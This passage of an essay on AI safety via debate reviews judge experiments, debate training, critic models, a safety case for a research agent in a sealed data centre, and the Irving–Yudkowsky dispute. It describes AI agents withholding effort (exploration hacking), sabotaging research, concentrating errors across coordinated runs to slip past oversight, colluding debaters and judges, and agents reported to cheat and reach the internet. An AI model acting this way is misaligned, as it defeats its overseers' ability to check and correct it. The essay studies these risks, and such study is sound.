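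Discussion among the judges did not help people either. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different language models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of copies of one model got slightly worse. Judges seem to benefit from a view they don't already have, which a second round between the same two debaters rarely supplies.

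Elasky and colleagues suggest having one model write the answer and another criticise it once, then showing the judge both the answer and the criticism. This is reasonable for a developer who needs one grade per answer. The developer should first use problems with known answers to test whether the critic is a better checker than the judge and whether the judge checks what it is told. The money saved by skipping rebuttals might be better spent on a critic from another model family, although these experiments did not test that.

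Rebuttals might still matter with a hostile questioner. A questioner rewarded for winning would have a reason to invent faults, and a judge who heard only the accusation could easily reject good work. Rebuttals mainly let the claimer defend a right answer against a false objection, and false objections were rare in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. When the questioners erred, they mostly approved wrong answers, which left the claimer nothing to rebut.

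## Training by debate and the safety argument built on it

Most of the debaters in the experiments with stories, code and puzzles were existing models instructed to argue. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters are also trained on the judge's verdicts, so that over many debates they learn to be honest. A developer could then try to argue that the resulting system is safe to use. There is much less evidence about this training than about how well judges decide debates.

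### How a verdict changes a model

Suppose a debater writes two different speeches from the same point in a debate. After one of them the judge ends up giving its side a probability of 0.7, and after the other 0.5. Training adjusts the network so that it becomes more likely to write the first speech and less likely to write the second. In the simplest method, the adjustment for a speech s is proportional to

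(r − b) · ∇ log π(s),

where π(s) is the probability that the model writes s, r is the judge's final probability for its side, and b is the average reward, here 0.6. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the network to make s more likely. The first speech has a factor of +0.1 and the second −0.1.

Debate training rewards winning, so it rewards honesty only if the truth wins more often. Suppose two equally skilled debaters defend opposite answers and the judge is right with probability a. A debater wins with probability a if it defends the true answer and 1 − a if it defends the false one, so choosing the true answer raises its probability of winning by 2a − 1. This advantage is 0.2 when the judge is 60% accurate and zero when the judge is 50% accurate.

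In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues tested whether training debaters to win makes the judge more accurate. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by self-play on the QuALITY stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4, could not read the stories. Its accuracy rose by about four percentage points, which adds 0.08 to the reward for choosing the truth. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not produce this gain. These results fit Irving and colleagues' hypothesis, but the experimenters assigned the debaters their answers, and the trained model would still defend a false one. The experiment therefore shows that training can make debates more useful to a judge, but it does not show that training makes a model honest.

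Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. The model earned rewards for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The verifier then learned from these solutions, using the known answers, and the cycle repeated. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure got better at checking the helpful solutions. By contrast, when a model was heavily trained for correct answers alone, people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking its solutions.

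But people got worse at checking the sneaky solutions. Nobody in this game points out the error to them, so this result shows what happens when a system learns to deceive and the judge has to find the error alone. The method also needs problems with known answers.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic model for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Experts graded a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The critic read each proof, listed its faults and gave a grade, and it earned a reward if its grade matched the experts'. But the critic could give a bad proof the right grade and invent the fault, so Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the faults were real, and made the critic's reward depend on that check too. The average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

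They then used the critic to train a proof-writing model, which they also rewarded for grading its own work honestly. In the last rounds of training, repeated criticisms and checks of those criticisms replaced the experts' grades. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students. The model could have earned reward by fooling the critic, but these results show that it mostly learned to write correct proofs instead. This is the strongest result of training on criticism, but it comes from a field where experts agree on what counts as a fault.

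Training two debaters against each other on less clear-cut questions has gone worse. Guan and Hou's small models learned little from the prover-estimator game in 2026, and Elasky and colleagues have so far only announced plans to train their models. Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours that models still lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning, whereas people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. He takes this as a sign that experiments do not yet test the kind of debate a superhuman system would have.

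### A research agent in an offline data centre

Buhl and colleagues sketch the safety case a developer would have to make in order to rely on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They do not think anyone could make this argument convincingly with current techniques.

The system is a slightly superhuman language model that an AI company uses for its own research. One copy gives advice but cannot run code. Another copy works as an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send this agent a question, such as how best to store context for a program that operates a computer. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take humans one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

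Buhl and colleagues analyse only the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data, and not the risks that it writes malicious code into its output or escapes from the data centre. They call the agent honest if its answers are correct, so even a sincere mistake counts as dishonesty. Their argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, an agent that is good at the game answers correctly almost all the time, it stays that accurate during deployment because training continues, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

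### Whether the agent plays as well as it can

The safety case requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other way of playing. It isn't enough for a debater to beat its usual opponent. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that two models of realistic size can reach such an equilibrium, evidence that training has levelled off, and a reason to think it levelled off at the global equilibrium instead of somewhere worse.

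They have little to offer on the last of these. Programs can efficiently find the equilibrium of a game small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. Training could also get stuck at a merely decent way of playing, and they have no good evidence that it won't. Irving and the other founders of Resolution, a non-profit research organisation started in 2026, write that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them.

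Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries. Over 100,000 debates, a winning counterargument that a debater uses once in 1,000 debates will come up about 100 times, and training will soon make it common. One that it uses once in a billion debates will almost certainly never come up, and the rewards will level off just as they would for a debater with nothing left to learn.

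It would be hard to tell from the finished work that the agent had withheld effort. Suppose the agent could solve half of a set of research problems but deliberately solves only a third. A developer who does not know what the agent can do could mistake the lower score for its best. Comparing its results on similar problems that it has no reason to avoid might reveal the gap, but the developer would have to guess which problems those are.

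Debate offers some protection against models holding back, because a debater that does so should lose to one that doesn't. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the claimer and continuing to train the questioner. If the claimer's reward hardly falls, the claimer probably wasn't leaving good moves unused. But a questioner that started as a copy of the claimer may avoid the same moves, in which case the test would miss the problem. They also suggest letting a weaker, trusted model write many speeches and pick the best. The improvement over its usual speeches would give a rough minimum for how much a stronger model should gain from exploring.

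They expect a real solution to need new methods for looking inside the network, and call this a major gap. One advantage of the approach is that nobody has to define or detect scheming. If the reward is trustworthy, it is enough to show that the model isn't giving up much of it.

### When winning means being right

Nobody can check directly whether the agent's answers are true, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the output of a hypothetical process that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and submit each one to a simulated human judge. A developer would have to show that well-trained debaters reach nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process is nearly always right.

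For the comparison with the process, Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished in May 2025. They hoped it would avoid obfuscated arguments, but its theorem turned out to protect true claims only when the arguments for them are stable. Irving hopes for more experiments with people, and for datasets built to reveal obfuscated arguments.

Even the full process could give the wrong answer. A researcher may know from long experience that an idea is unpromising without being able to derive this step by step. Worse, a debater might define a term differently in different parts of the argument, as with "the iceberg" in the physics debates, and a judge who sees only one small question at a time would not notice. Cross-examination would expose the change, but nobody has yet combined it with prover-estimator debate.

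Human error is probably the hardest part. If judges are wrong at random 10% of the time, correct answers still earn more on average, and the noise cancels out over many debates. But suppose judges are right 98% of the time except on one recognisable type of question, which makes up 5% of the total and on which 60% of them prefer the wrong answer. They are right about 95% of the time overall, but training on their verdicts teaches the agent to answer that type of question wrongly every time.

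Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring such errors in trial debates on mathematics, where the right answers are known. The results may not show how people judge research plans, where confirmation bias, for instance, could have a larger effect. They also do not know how small the errors would have to be.

Irving and others propose letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong. This could work well if the debaters know more about human biases than the judges do. An honest debater would ask to reach the conclusion by another route instead of having to overcome the judge's prejudice. But a dishonest debater would want to block any question that was about to expose them. If blocking carries no penalty, the debate may never reach such a question, and if the judge has to approve each block, the judge needs to recognise their own bias. The proposal is a sketch and gives no rule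 for when to allow a block. A penalty for blocking, like the one Barnes and Christiano's rules impose for choosing the next topic, might discourage misuse, but it would also penalise an honest debater who faces a heavily biased judge.

### Debaters and judges that work together

A model trained to predict human verdicts decides most of the debates, and it might deliberately misrepresent those verdicts to help the system it is judging. Buhl and colleagues would use tests to show that the judge model is too weak at deception and planning to do this. They are unsure whether tests could show this for a model good enough to judge the debates.

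The debaters could also collude. Their rewards add up to zero, so neither can gain from a deal unless the other loses. But two copies of the same model then earn an average of zero however they play, whether both argue perfectly or both keep quiet about a flaw. Training ends this silence only if one of them sometimes exposes the flaw and is rewarded for it. Collusion between copies is therefore difficult to distinguish from withheld effort, so a developer cannot rule out just one of them.

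*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how groups of AI agents at OpenAI worked together that summer to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. Those agents were not opponents in a zero-sum game, so it is unknown how readily debaters would do the same. But the episode shows that developers cannot simply assume that separate agents will act independently.

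### Training that continues during deployment

A model might behave well in training and differently once it is in use. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose continuing the training during use. Debaters argue over every answer and action, for example whether an action was the right next step for a research question, and the developers retrain the model at regular intervals with the same rewards as before. To argue that this solves the problem, a developer would have to show that the updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model.

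The research paper gets a stricter check. The developers have a version of the model, trained for checking, debate the paper n times, and they use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five in a row about 0.03% of the time. A true paper with a 95% chance each time would pass all five 77% of the time. Repeating the debate helps only if the mistakes are independent, and a paper that exploits a systematic human error may pass all five debates as easily as one.

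Buhl and colleagues also give a formula for the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system. Let h be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, T the total number of decisions, and ε the share of wrong answers that remains after training. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

h · k · √T + h · ε · T.

The first term is the loss from adapting to new situations, and its average per decision shrinks as T grows. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so continued training never removes it. With k = 100 and ε = 1%, the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions. Beyond that, most of the possible loss comes from errors the debate game fails to catch.

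Both terms contain h. The whole approach therefore works only where no single decision can do much damage.

### How much harm a few errors can do

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses each of its remaining errors to do as much harm as possible. They then ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would require, and whether the agent can take that many before the data centre is reset.

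Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1%, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. A run then contains ten errors on average. If the errors occurred independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run would be less than one in a million.

A scheming agent would concentrate its errors rather than spread them at random. In 100 runs it takes 100,000 actions, and an average error rate of 1% allows 1,000 errors. It could put 30 errors into each of 33 runs, behave perfectly in the other 67, and stay within the limit. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument fails if the runs can coordinate, and that copies of the same model might do so without exchanging any messages. This would not take much sophistication, because every copy could follow the same rule, such as sabotaging only work on a particular topic. A developer would therefore need to limit the error rate within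 each run or for each topic, not just the average.

An agent might also commit sabotage without making false statements, by misleading its readers over many papers with true claims and slanted emphasis. Holland and colleagues found the same freedom in doubly-efficient debate. Because training continues, the agent may also become more capable during deployment and need fewer bad actions than the developers calculated.

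If one act is enough to cause a disaster, the last claim is false by definition. Retraining doesn't help, because it comes after the act. Buhl and colleagues tentatively suggest two ideas for such cases. Debaters could argue about many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, which should reduce the chance of a bad one. Methods that uncover withheld effort might also help developers find the situations in which a model would behave badly and train it on them in advance. Buhl and colleagues are "far from confident" in these techniques. In the meantime, they think a carefully confined early system could do useful research on making later, more dangerous systems safe.

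### Irving and Yudkowsky on systems above human level

At a conference in August 2026, Irving debated whether that research could succeed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and the listener raised or lowered his hand to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them, and Irving raised his hand high.

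Irving does not claim that debate would work on a superintelligence today. He told 80,000 Hours that there is no good solution to obfuscated arguments and that no oversight method now in use definitely works at scale. He also expects a sharp change when systems pass human level, because all the evidence so far comes from systems that people can mostly supervise. A Go program trained only against a weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent and then loses badly to strong players. Irving fears that a model trained against a judge it outmatches would fail in the same way.

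Irving hopes that good behaviour can sustain itself. As people lose the ability to supervise the models, the models increasingly supervise one another, and a model that is close enough to good might keep steering its successors in the right direction. With other training methods, the same process could have terrible results. Irving thinks theory can help tell the safe methods from the dangerous ones in advance. Researchers can describe a superintelligent debater mathematically, with abilities that nobody can explain or check, and try to prove whether a given protocol would keep it honest.

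Resolution exists to do this on a large scale. It seeks asymptotic guarantees, meaning proofs that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. Its founders expect to prove such guarantees only under simplifying assumptions, not for real neural networks, and they plan to test those assumptions by experiment. They are also pursuing other approaches, and say that all of them could fail. They want AI systems to do much of the work, partly because a computer can check a proof.

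Yudkowsky explained his pessimism about this kind of plan in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that people who rate AI systems make predictable errors, which a system that becomes very good at earning high ratings will learn to exploit. Setting AI systems against each other stops working once they are clever enough to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Training a system on the right objective does not make it care about that objective. And the first time a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, there is no chance to learn from a failure and try again. In *The Problem*, an essay Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) conclude that with anything like current methods, the expected outcome of building superintelligence is human extinction.

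Each of these objections applies to a step in Buhl and colleagues' argument. Predictable errors undermine the claim that winning means being right, coordination undermines the contest between debaters, and the lack of a second try rules out learning from mistakes during deployment. Irving acknowledges most of these problems too. He and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about whether people can learn enough before superintelligence exists. Irving thinks that proofs about simplified models, together with small experiments that try to reproduce the expected failures, can show which methods will hold up. Yudkowsky expects the decisive failures to appear only once the system is too powerful to correct.

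The evidence favours Yudkowsky on the current state of the methods. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that no developer can yet support all four claims in their safety case. But this does not show that the gaps are impossible to close, and the case concerns a slightly superhuman agent in a sealed data centre, where people could still discover and correct some failures.

That stage may be short. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, and he would like the slowdown to start now. The three people who proposed debate in 2018 have different expectations. Irving recalls that Amodei already believed around that time that good behaviour in training would carry over as models grew, which Irving doubted. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control,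 and hopes that AI systems will find the solution during the rapid progress leading up to superintelligence.
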